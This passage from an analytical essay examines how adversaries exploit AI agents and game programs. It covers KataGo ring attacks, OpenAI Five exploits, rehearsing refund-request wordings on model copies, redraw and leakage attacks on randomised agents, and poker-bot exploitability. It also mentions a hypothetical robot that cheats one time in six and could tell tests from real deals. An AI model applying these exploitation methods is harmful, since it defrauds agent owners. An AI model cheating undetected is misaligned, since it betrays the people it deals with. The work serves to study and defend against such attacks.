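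The usual fix was to have a program save the position after a loss and choose a different move next time. Fritz, a commercial chess program, still does this. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* describes a learning file that helps it repeat wins and avoid repeating losses. Ban pointed out that the move the program changes is often not the one that lost the game, and may not even be a bad one, so the program avoids losing the same way again without identifying the mistake.

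### Rehearsing against a copy of a Go program

The most thorough example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo.

Their adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the weights. After training with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It otherwise played terribly and lost to human amateurs.

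The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo searched much deeper, taking over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's weights were fixed, but its search involves chance, so it can play different moves in the same position. This randomness did little to protect it. The adversary planned with a simplified model of KataGo that left out its search, so it often predicted the wrong move. The adversary still won because KataGo misjudged a whole class of positions, and exploiting that flaw didn't depend on any one sequence of moves.

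This also made the trick easy to pass on. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the method and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Later repairs to KataGo

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning against a version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks. It still used rings, with slight changes, and won 47% of games against a repaired network searching at superhuman depth.

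Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. They found another ring attack that won 56% of games against KataGo's newer May 2024 network, even when the network searched 16 times as deeply as in the 97.3% result. They also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at a lower search depth.

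Next they ran an arms race for nine rounds, training a defender against the latest attacker and then an attacker against the new defender. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker that had never trained against the intermediate defenders beat it in 81% of games at moderate search depth, after less than 5% as much training. A defender with a different type of neural network also lost to ring attacks.

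These repairs made KataGo harder to exploit, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting it impractical. The results are still discouraging for an owner who has just patched an agent, because a patch that stops the known attack every time may be very little evidence that the agent can withstand the next one.

### The public against OpenAI Five

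OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, held up much better. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 7,257 competitive games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, so some of those may not have been serious attempts. Without the abandoned games, its loss rate was about 1%.

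One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots ten times. At the average rate of 42 human wins in 7,257 games, a team would need about 1,700 games to win ten, so luck is not a plausible explanation. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team avoided large fights, attacked undefended parts of the map, and used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to escape and destroy buildings. The team used this strategy consistently, and players shared the bots' weaknesses on online forums.

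OpenAI Five sampled each of its roughly 20,000 actions in a full-length game from a probability distribution, so it wasn't deterministic. It may also have changed during the event, since Berner and colleagues date the end of its training to April 22, the day after the event. No two games would have been identical, but the same strategy kept working for the ten-win team.

Few others repeated their success. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair for a four-day event, but the public had no copy of the bot to practise on, whereas the Go adversary could play as many games as its makers could pay for.

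OpenAI's earlier bot for the one-on-one version of the game had been easier to trick. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an event where players tried to beat the bot by any means in more than 1,000 games. The successful exploits fell into three types. In one, the player led a growing crowd of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. A few days before the event, a professional had beaten the bot by buying an unusual item, and OpenAI had added that purchase to the bot's training. It expected similar fixes to work for the new exploits.

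### One flaw in many copies

Few Dota players could do what the ten-win team did, but a trick that works on a shopping agent may be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste. The same agent may also be running in many shops.

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same model with the same instructions, and each wording of a forbidden refund request has a 5% chance of getting a "yes". If the agents generate a new reply to every request, an exploiter who sends one request to each shop gets about 50 refunds. If each shop stores its own first reply and reuses it, the exploiter still gets about 50 refunds, but can then return to the shops that said "yes".

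If all the shops pin their answers the same way, for example by greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic, they all give the same reply to the same wording. The exploiter who tries 20 wordings on one shop has a 64% chance of finding one that works, assuming the wordings are independent, and that wording will then work on all 1,000 shops.

The exploiter may be able to rehearse without contacting the shop. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, they can download it and practise on that. If it runs on a commercial service, they can open their own account. They usually won't know the shop's private instructions, so their copy will be imperfect, but the Go adversary shows that a rough copy can be enough. Rehearsal also gets around defences that charge for each attempt or block the account, because the owner never sees the failed attempts.

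Using different models in different shops would limit the damage. When Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other superhuman Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. Humans who understood the trick did better and used it to beat several different programs. Two copies of one model share many more weaknesses, as Anthropic found when its AI shop manager had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper.

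Giving each one its own random seed would also make the shops' answers differ, but only on requests where the model could easily answer either way. If the model accepts a particular forged letter 97% of the time, about 970 of the 1,000 shops will still accept it.

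## What does a mixed strategy guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Anyone who can run a copy of a pinned agent can predict its action and prepare for it. If the agent picks its action at random, even a perfect copy reveals only the probability of each action. Game theorists worked out in the 1920s how much protection this offers. The protection disappears if the exploiter can see a random draw early or discard it.

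### Matching pennies

The standard example is a game called matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their choices at the same time. Even wins a penny if the choices match, and Odd wins a penny if they don't.

If Even always plays heads and Odd knows it, Odd plays tails and wins every round. Any other fixed pattern also fails once Odd works it out. But if Even chooses by tossing a fair coin, the pennies match half the time whatever Odd does, and Even's average payoff is zero. This holds even if Odd knows about the coin, because heads and tails do equally well against it.

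The best mixed strategy doesn't always use each option equally often. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives the example of a card game in which one player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3 and the other guesses it, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. The guesser pays the picker one unit per guess. A picker who always chooses the same card gets 1 unit from a guesser who knows the habit. Picking each card a third of the time guarantees an average of about 1.67, since the guesser's best reply is to guess 2 first. Picking card 2 a fifth of the time and each of the others two-fifths of the time raises the guaranteed average to 1.8.

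### A game with two queues

A made-up agent handles expense claims, which arrive in a left queue and a right queue. It has time to check only one queue a day. An exploiter who wants to get a padded claim through has to choose a queue. If the agent checks that queue, the exploiter pays the agent's owner a fine of 4. If the agent checks the other one, the claim costs the owner 2. The agent can also close both queues for the day, and then nobody gains or loses. The owner's payoffs are:

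| Agent's action | Exploiter plays Left | Exploiter plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (check the left queue) | 4 | −2 |
| B (check the right queue) | −2 | 4 |
| Safe (close both) | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always plays A, an exploiter who knows this uses the right queue and the owner loses 2 every day. Always playing B fails in the same way. The best pinned action is therefore Safe, which guarantees 0.

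Suppose the agent tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B. Against Left, the owner gets 4 half the time and loses 2 half the time, which averages 1. Against Right, the average is also 1. Even an exploiter who knows from the agent's code that it tosses a coin gains nothing by choosing one queue over the other.

The agent can't guarantee more than 1 on average, because the exploiter can toss a coin too, to pick a queue. A and B then each earn an average of 1, and Safe earns 0.

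### The minimax theorem

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a *value*, a payoff that one player can guarantee and that the other can stop them from exceeding.

Let aᵢⱼ be the agent's payoff when it plays action i and the exploiter plays action j, and let xᵢ and yⱼ be the probabilities with which they play them. The agent's average payoff is

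K(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ

and the minimax theorem is

max over x [ min over y K(x, y) ] = V = min over y [ max over x K(x, y) ]

On the left, the agent chooses its odds first, and the exploiter learns them and makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the exploiter chooses its odds first and the agent replies. The left side can't be larger than the right, because the agent can't guarantee itself more than the exploiter can hold it to. Proving that the two sides are equal is harder. Raghavan recounts that the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected they might not be equal in general.

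In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who chooses the best odds loses nothing by revealing them first, because the average payoff they can guarantee is the same whether they go first or second. Without randomness, going first can be a serious disadvantage. In matching pennies, a player who has to announce heads or tails loses every round because the opponent can choose the winning reply.

An exploiter who knows the odds can't break the guarantee by randomizing, either. The agent's best mix earns at least V against each of the exploiter's actions, so it earns at least V against any mix of them.

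In small games, we can find the best odds by making the exploiter indifferent between its actions. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) calls this method equalising payoffs. A well-chosen bluffing rate in poker works the same way. If the agent plays A with probability a and B otherwise, it earns 6a − 2 on average against Left and 4 − 6a against Right. These are equal when a is 1/2. If the agent instead plays A 60% of the time, it earns 1.6 against Left but only 0.4 against Right, so an exploiter who knows the odds will always choose Right. For larger games, a computer can find the highest number v such that some mix earns at least v on average against every action of the opponent. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves well.

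The guarantee covers only the average result. On any one day, the owner of the claims agent has an even chance of losing 2. The chance that the owner is behind overall is still about 17% after ten padded claims, but falls to less than one in 2,000 after a hundred.

### Why being unexploitable is not the same as winning

Some games have a negative value for one player, meaning that the best average result the player can guarantee is a loss. Karlin and Peres describe one in which a player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and an opponent picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The hider's best mix is to use the left hand two-thirds of the time. This limits the average loss to two-thirds of a coin per round, whatever the opponent does, but the hider would still do better not to play. An owner who has found the best mix for a service should therefore still ask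 whether the agent ought to offer it at all.

The best mix also doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. If the exploiter in the claims game uses the left queue every day, an agent that tosses a coin still earns 1 a day, while always playing A would earn 4. The agent could play A more often, but then it would become exploitable. If it played A 70% of the time, it would earn 2.2 against Left but lose 0.2 on average against Right, so an opponent who noticed the change and switched to Right would leave the owner worse off than if the agent had played Safe.

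The best mix does profit from some blunders. In another of Karlin and Peres's games, both players write down a whole number. The player with the higher number wins $1 if the numbers differ by one, and pays $2 if they differ by more. The best mix is to write 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It breaks even on average against anyone who sticks to those three numbers, in any proportions. But it wins an average of $1.25 a round from someone who always writes 4, and $2 from someone who always writes 5. These opponents lose money because their numbers do badly against the mix, not because they are predictable.

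### What happens if the exploiter can discard draws?

So far the exploiter has had to accept the result of the agent's coin toss. Suppose instead that the claims system immediately tells people whether the agent will check their claim, and lets them withdraw and resubmit it. Each submission triggers a new coin toss.

The exploiter always uses the left queue. If the agent draws B, the exploiter leaves the claim in. If it draws A, the exploiter withdraws the claim and resubmits it. With N draws in total, the exploiter pays the fine only if all N come up A, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ. The owner therefore expects

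4 × 2⁻ᴺ − 2 × (1 − 2⁻ᴺ) = −2 + 6 × 2⁻ᴺ

That is 1 with one draw, −0.5 with two, and −1.25 with three, and it approaches −2 as the number of draws grows. With two free draws, the mix is already worse than Safe.

Changing the odds doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose the agent plays A and B with probability q each, and Safe the rest of the time. A fresh draw then earns the owner 2q on average, so an exploiter with two draws keeps B or Safe and redraws only after A. The owner expects −2q + q × 2q = 2q² − 2q, which is negative for every q above zero up to the maximum of 1/2. Playing Safe more often only makes the loss smaller. If the agent plays Safe a third of the time (q = 1/3), the owner expects to lose 0.44 instead of 0.5. Playing A more often than B doesn't work either, because the exploiter can switch to the right queue.

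The exploiter does even better if they see the draw before choosing a queue. They don't need a second draw, because they can use the queue that the agent isn't checking. The owner then loses 2 every time the agent plays A or B.

So the value of 1 depends on two conditions. The draw must be *binding*, meaning that the exploiter can't discard it to avoid its consequences. It must also stay hidden until the exploiter has committed to an action. Matching pennies meets both conditions because the players show their coins at the same time and then pay what they owe. An agent that answers questions in a chat window often meets neither, because it answers first and the caller then decides what to do with the answer.

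### How much should a redraw cost?

The owner can discourage redraws by charging for them. Once the agent has drawn A, the exploiter stands to lose 4. Another draw has an even chance of turning that loss into a gain of 2, an improvement of 6, so a redraw is worth 3 on average. If each redraw costs at least 3 and the fee goes to the owner, the owner is again guaranteed at least 1 on average, whatever the exploiter does.

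With a lower fee, the exploiter keeps redrawing until the agent draws B, which takes one redraw on average. The owner therefore collects an average of one fee and loses 2. A fee of 2.50 would leave the owner 0.50 ahead on average, which is still better than Safe.

If each redraw requires a delay or tedious form-filling instead of a fee paid to the owner, the owner collects nothing, and a burden slightly too small to deter the exploiter achieves nothing. An exploiter who loses 2.90 worth of time on each redraw will still continue until the agent draws B, and the owner will still lose 2.

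Charging only for redraws spares honest people who submit a claim once. But the agent then needs some form of memory to recognise a resubmitted claim.

### Why some pinned action always beats free redraws

The claims game isn't a special case. In any game of this type,

worst outcome in the mix ≤ best pinned guarantee ≤ value of the game

A mix's worst outcome is the lowest payoff any of its actions can produce against any reply. In the claims game, the three numbers are −2, 0 and 1.

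The left-hand inequality holds because pinning any action the mix sometimes uses guarantees at least the mix's worst outcome, which is the lowest payoff across all the actions it uses. The best pinned action guarantees at least as much. The right-hand inequality holds because a pinned action is itself a mix, with all the probability on one action, so the best mix guarantees at least as much as the best pinned action.

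An exploiter who gets unlimited redraws without penalty can always obtain the outcome in the mix that is worst for the agent. They choose the reply that makes that outcome possible and keep redrawing until the agent draws the matching action. Randomising then never beats the best pinned action, whatever odds the owner chooses. When draws are binding and hidden from the exploiter, the best mix does at least as well as any pinned action.

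A fixed action sometimes guarantees as much as a mixed strategy. In a game from Karlin and Peres, one action earns 2 or 3, depending on the opponent, and the other earns 1 or 0. Always playing the first action guarantees 2, which is the value of the game, so no mixed strategy can guarantee more. Decisions about forged invoices also have one action that is better whatever the opponent does, so randomising them would only add the risk that an exploiter retries until a draw goes their way.

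### When the draw leaks

Researchers who plan patrols for guards and police have run into the same problem. They usually model patrolling as a game in which the defender chooses the odds of each possible patrol and the attacker studies those odds before striking. According to *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), most of these models assume that the attacker knows the odds but can't observe any part of the plan actually drawn. That assumption fails if the attacker can learn where some of today's guards are.

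Xu and colleagues consider such leaks a significant concern in practice, and their experiments confirmed that planners need to allow for them. This is hard because, even in the simplest security games, a key step in computing the best odds under leakage is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

In the claims game, leaking the choice on one day in three is enough to eliminate the coin toss's advantage over Safe. An AI agent could leak its choice in many ways, such as by writing it in a log that a customer can open or by telling someone who asks.

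### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

Some people study an agent without trying to exploit it. A customer may want to know whether the agent will cheat them, and then its unpredictability is a problem for both sides.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a situation in which Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Alice can pay to simulate the robot first, for example by running a copy. The simulation may reveal the action the robot will take, or only the probabilities with which it chooses.

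If Bob's robot plays rock-paper-scissors by picking each action with probability one third, Alice gains nothing from a simulation that reveals only those probabilities. But she can win every game if the simulation reveals which action the robot will play.

Where Bob puts the randomness also matters. He could build three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, and send one at random. The odds in a single game would be the same as before, but each robot is deterministic, so Alice can use either kind of simulation to learn exactly what she will face. An owner who picks a random seed once, at launch, is in much the same position if an outsider can copy the agent along with its seed.

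### How randomness can cost trust

The study's central example is a trust game. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, which will produce a profit of $40,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each get $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps Alice's $100,000. If Alice walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bob does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts him, so Alice walks out in the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own).

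In the earlier model of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), the simulating player pays a fee, learns the other player's actual action and plays the best response to it. This helps both Alice and Bob. If a simulation costs $2,000, in one equilibrium the robot cooperates 98% of the time, while Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts without simulating the rest of the time. She makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000.

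The deal collapses if the simulation reveals only probabilities. Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that defects 1% of the time instead, and Alice would still trust it after simulating, because she would still expect to gain. He can keep going. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it earns Alice, in thousands of dollars,

20r − 100(1 − r)

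on average, which stays positive until r falls to 100/120. (The paper prints this as 83.5%, but it is 83.3%.) Bob's robot can therefore cheat almost one time in six without losing her trust. At that rate he makes about $33,300 per deal, against $20,000 with an honest robot.

But Alice now gains nothing from the deal, so the simulation leaves her with a net loss. She has no reason to simulate, and if she doesn't, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all. So she walks out, and they both end up with nothing. A customer has the same reason to avoid a shop's agent whose private randomness leaves room for cheating, even if the owner added it only to deter thieves.

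Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, simulating the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. This result may apply to a lot of ordinary business, since an agent that answers requests normally moves second.

The outlook is better if Alice can trust the robot partially without its knowing. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She then prefers partial trust to full trust once the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he has a reason to keep the rate above that level. In the resulting equilibrium, he mostly sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time but occasionally sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially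 without checking. With a $2,000 fee, Alice's average profit is about $3,400 and Bob's is about $17,200.

Private randomness can also make cooperation possible. In another of the study's examples, Bob has to put his profits in a password-protected account after working with Alice. If Alice can predict the robot's draws, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to work with her. If she can see only the probabilities, a random password keeps the money safe. An owner might therefore want to let customers predict whether the agent will honour a deal, while keeping its passwords unpredictable to everyone.

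Real customers and exploiters will rarely see a robot's exact probabilities. They are more likely to run it many times and count how often it takes each action. Kovařík and colleagues leave this type of simulation for future work. If a robot cheats one time in six, thirteen test runs would catch it cheating at least once about 91% of the time, provided that it couldn't tell tests from real deals.

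### Opponents who can see past draws

An exploiter may also see an agent's earlier draws but not the current one. Computer scientists have studied this case through *online algorithms*, which must respond to each request before the next one arrives.

Paging is a classic example. A computer has a small fast memory that holds k pages of data and a large slow memory that holds the rest. When a program requests a page that isn't in the fast memory, a *page fault* occurs, and the paging algorithm has to evict one page to make room. The algorithm's *competitive ratio* is, roughly, the number of faults it causes divided by the fewest possible with all the requests known in advance, for the sequence of requests where that ratio is highest.

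No deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio below k. Suppose there are k + 1 pages. An opponent who can predict the algorithm always requests the page it has just evicted, so every request causes a fault. Someone who knew the future would evict the page whose next use is furthest away, causing at most about one fault in every k requests. The deterministic rule of evicting the page that has gone unused for longest achieves a ratio of k.

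Randomness improves on this dramatically if the opponent can't see the draws. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, describes a method called Marking. It marks each page when a program requests it, and evicts a page at random from those without a mark. When every page has a mark and another fault occurs, it wipes the marks and starts again. Its ratio is at most 2Hₖ, where

Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

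More complicated algorithms achieve Hₖ, and no algorithm can do better. For a memory of 100 pages, Hₖ is about 5.2, while the best deterministic ratio is 100.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, showed how much a randomized algorithm's guarantee depends on what the opponent can see. An *oblivious adversary* knows the algorithm but has to write out all the requests before the algorithm makes any random draws. The ratio of 5.2 applies to this adversary. An *adaptive offline adversary* sees each draw before making the next request. The algorithm's cost is then compared with the lowest possible cost of handling those requests, worked out in hindsight.

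Randomness does not help against the adaptive offline adversary, because if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio, a deterministic algorithm can achieve it too. The proof treats the process as a game in which the adversary makes a request, the algorithm answers, and both can see everything so far. The adversary wins if it pushes the algorithm's ratio above the target. If the adversary had a sure way to win, it would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore every randomised one, since a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. So if a randomised algorithm meets the target, the adversary has no sure way to win. A deterministic algorithm can then meet the target by always choosing an answer that still leaves the adversary no sure way to win.

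Ben-David and colleagues also considered an *adaptive online adversary*, who sees past draws but has to handle its own requests as it makes them. Randomness can help only to a limited extent against this adversary, because if a randomised algorithm has a ratio of c against it, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c².

A badly chosen randomised algorithm can be much worse than a deterministic one. One paging method evicts a page completely at random at each fault. With a memory of k pages, its competitive ratio is k against an adaptive online adversary, but an adaptive offline adversary can force it up to k × Hₖ, or about 519 for 100 pages. Evicting the page unused for longest keeps the ratio at 100 against all three adversaries, because this rule makes no random choices for them to observe.

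Seeing past draws wouldn't help the exploiter in the claims game, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. It would help in paging, where earlier draws determine which pages are in memory now. A guard who tosses a fair coin at dusk to choose between two doors, then stays at that door until dawn, has the same weakness, because a thief can walk past at midnight and see which door is guarded.

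## How do poker programs randomise, and how exploitable are they?

Poker suits a mixed strategy better than most games. In heads-up Texas hold'em, the two-player form that most researchers study, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Before any cards appear, one player must put in a "big blind" and the other a "small blind" half that size. They swap roles after every hand.

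A program that bet only with strong cards would reveal them by betting, so it has to bluff sometimes. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, the program bets 10 more, and the opponent holds cards that beat only a bluff. If a third of the program's bets here are bluffs, calling wins 20 chips a third of the time and loses 10 otherwise, which averages zero. If the program never bluffed, the opponent could safely fold every time. If it bluffed half the time, calling would earn 5 chips on average.

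Players pay for every hand, so each of the program's random choices is binding. An opponent who dislikes a raise can fold, but loses the chips they have already put in the pot and can't make the program choose again with the same cards. The opponent sees the raise before responding but doesn't know whether it is a bluff.

Researchers measure results in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750. A professional should aim to win at least 50, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

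### From a simplified game to a random action

In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the bet sizes, and the game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In *no-limit* hold'em players can bet any number of their remaining chips, so there are about 10¹⁶⁰. No computer can work out separate odds for that many situations, so developers solve a smaller game that resembles the real one.

Poker programs shrink the game in two ways. They consider only a few bet sizes, and may treat an opponent's bet of $101 as $100. They also group similar hands and play all the hands in a group the same way. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands of the last round into 1.25 million groups for its advance plan.

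The usual way to find good odds for the smaller game is *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR. The program plays against itself, and after each round it works out how much more or less each action would have earned than its current mix did. This difference is the action's *regret*. If Rₜ(a) is the total regret of action a after t rounds, and R⁺ₜ(a) is the same total with negative values replaced by zero, the next mix plays a with probability

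pₜ₊₁(a) = R⁺ₜ(a) / Σ_b R⁺ₜ(b)

where the sum covers all the available actions. If no action has positive regret, the program plays them all equally often. This rule is called *regret matching*.

The claims agent from the previous section, for example, starts by playing A (check the left queue), B (check the right queue) and Safe (close both) with probability 1/3 each. Suppose the opponent uses the left queue in the first round. A would have earned 4, B −2 and Safe 0, and the mix earned 2/3 on average, so the regrets are 3.33, −2.67 and −0.67. Only A has positive regret, so the agent plays A with certainty in the second round. The opponent now uses the right queue, and the agent loses 2. B would have earned 6 more and Safe 2 more.

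| | A | B | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 3.33 | −2.67 | −0.67 |
| Regret from round 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Probability in round 3 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% |

Single rounds can swing wildly, as the second one did. But if both sides keep learning this way in a two-player zero-sum game, each side's average mix over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium, which here means choosing A and B with equal probability.

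Because a poker hand involves a series of decisions, the number of complete plans, or pure strategies, is enormous. Leduc hold'em, a toy version with six cards, has 288 decision points but more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies. CFR avoids listing them by keeping a separate regret total for each action at each decision point. It weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point, leaving out the player's own choices. The regret is called "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if the player had tried to reach that point, which lets the program keep learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

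During a real game, the program looks up the probability of each action in the current situation and generates a random number to choose one.

### Cepheus

In 2015 this approach essentially solved limit hold'em. Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, ran a variant called CFR+ on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. CFR+ never lets a regret total fall below zero, so an action that has done badly comes back into use as soon as it proves useful. (In the example above, B would have entered round 3 with a total of 6 instead of 3.33.)

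The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. This figure is measured rather than estimated, because limit hold'em is just small enough for a computer to find the most damaging reply to a given strategy.

Bowling and colleagues stopped at about 1 mbb because even a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably profit from an edge that small. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With an edge of 1 mbb, this person would still have about a one in 20 chance of finishing behind through bad luck.

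### Leading bots that did worse than folding

Nobody could run the same measurement on no-limit hold'em, so developers compared their programs by playing them against each other in an annual competition. In 2016, every match between the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. These small margins made the programs look closely matched, which seemed to imply that they were close to perfect.

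*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) uses a test called *local best response* to check how exploitable poker bots are. The tester plays ordinary poker against the bot but knows how likely the bot is to take each action with each hand it might hold. The tester starts by treating all of these hands as equally likely. After each action by the bot, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the bot would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if half of the bot's possible hands are strong, and it bets 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, a bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 75%.

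The tester then compares its options on the crude assumption that nobody will bet again after its own action. Say the pot holds 10 chips and the tester would win 40% of the time if both players just checked (passed without betting) to the end. Checking is then worth 4. If it bets 10, the bot will fold 60% of the time. When the bot calls, it will tend to have better cards, so the tester wins only 30% of the time. The bet is worth

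0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6

so the tester bets. Since all this is legal poker, the best possible opponent must do at least as well on average. The test therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability.

All four competition bots that Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than 3,000 milli-big-blinds per hand. Act1 lost the least, about 3,300, and a 2013 version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean lost about 5,060. Each bot would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Slumbot, which had beaten Act1 in the competition, lost more than Act1 in the test.

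The bots chose their actions at random, but that didn't protect them here, because the tester profited from errors in the bots' betting probabilities and didn't need to predict individual actions. A bot that plays a whole group of hands alike will bet too often with some of them and too rarely with others. The tester could exploit this without unexpected bet sizes, winning more than 4,700 mbb per hand even when it used only sizes from Hyperborean's own set.

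Lisý and Bowling also tested a bot that treated every hand separately but used very few bet sizes. The tester lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to those sizes, but won about 2,400 mbb per hand when it could choose from 56, because the bot had to round unfamiliar bets to one of its own sizes.

A human opponent would have needed many hands to estimate the bots' odds, so actual losses would probably have been smaller. But local best response can also greatly underestimate how exploitable a bot is. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes a later test that won significantly more from a newer Slumbot than local best response did.

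### Computing the odds during play

These results are now out of date. While Lisý and Bowling were writing, they and their colleagues were finishing DeepStack, which doesn't store a complete strategy. At each turn, it calculates new probabilities for its possible actions based on the current cards and bets, uses them to pick an action at random, and then discards them. A neural network estimates what would happen later in the hand, so the program doesn't have to calculate that far ahead. Each decision takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

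In late 2016 DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb per hand. Local best response failed to exploit it, losing more than 350 mbb per hand. Moravčík and colleagues proved that the method's exploitability can be made as small as one likes with good enough estimates and enough computing. But the proof doesn't cover the version that played, because that version considered only a few bet sizes to keep up with human players.

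Libratus faced stronger opponents in January 2017, when it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit poker over 20 days against four specialists competing for a share of $200,000. It won by 147 mbb per hand. Libratus followed a stored plan, the *blueprint*, in the early rounds. It calculated a more detailed strategy when a hand reached the third round, or earlier if the rest of the game was small enough. If an opponent then made a bet that this strategy didn't include, Libratus added the bet and solved the rest of the hand again. In a small test game, this method reduced exploitability to 119 mbb per hand, compared with 1,465 when the bet was rounded.

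### Libratus's nightly repairs

In the early rounds Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets, and the professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that a program ranked the holes they had found each day and patched the top three overnight. Some of the larger holes took more than one night to fix. Dong Kim, one of the four professionals, told TribLive, in *how a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, that they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day".

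According to the technical account, Libratus picked first-round bet sizes that its opponents often used and that were far from any size already in its blueprint strategy. A supercomputer then calculated responses to them, and by morning Libratus could add those responses to the blueprint.

These repairs differed from KataGo's, which new attackers kept getting around. Libratus used its opponents' play only to choose which bets to prepare for, then computed responses meant to hold up against anyone who made those bets. Brown and Sandholm avoided tailoring the program to the four players' habits, because that could have made it exploitable. But the repairs were tested less severely than KataGo's, since the four players had only 20 days and no copy of Libratus to practise on.

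### Why the odds have to fit together

A program that recalculates its odds at every decision can go wrong even if each calculation is correct. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variant of matching pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then puts the second player in one of two equally likely situations, and the second player also chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't.

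Let p and q be the second player's probabilities of heads in the two situations. Because the first player chooses before knowing which situation will come up, only the average of p and q matters, and the second player is safe whenever that average is 1/2. One equilibrium strategy is to play heads in the first situation and tails in the second (p = 1, q = 0), and another is to toss a fair coin in both (p = q = 1/2).

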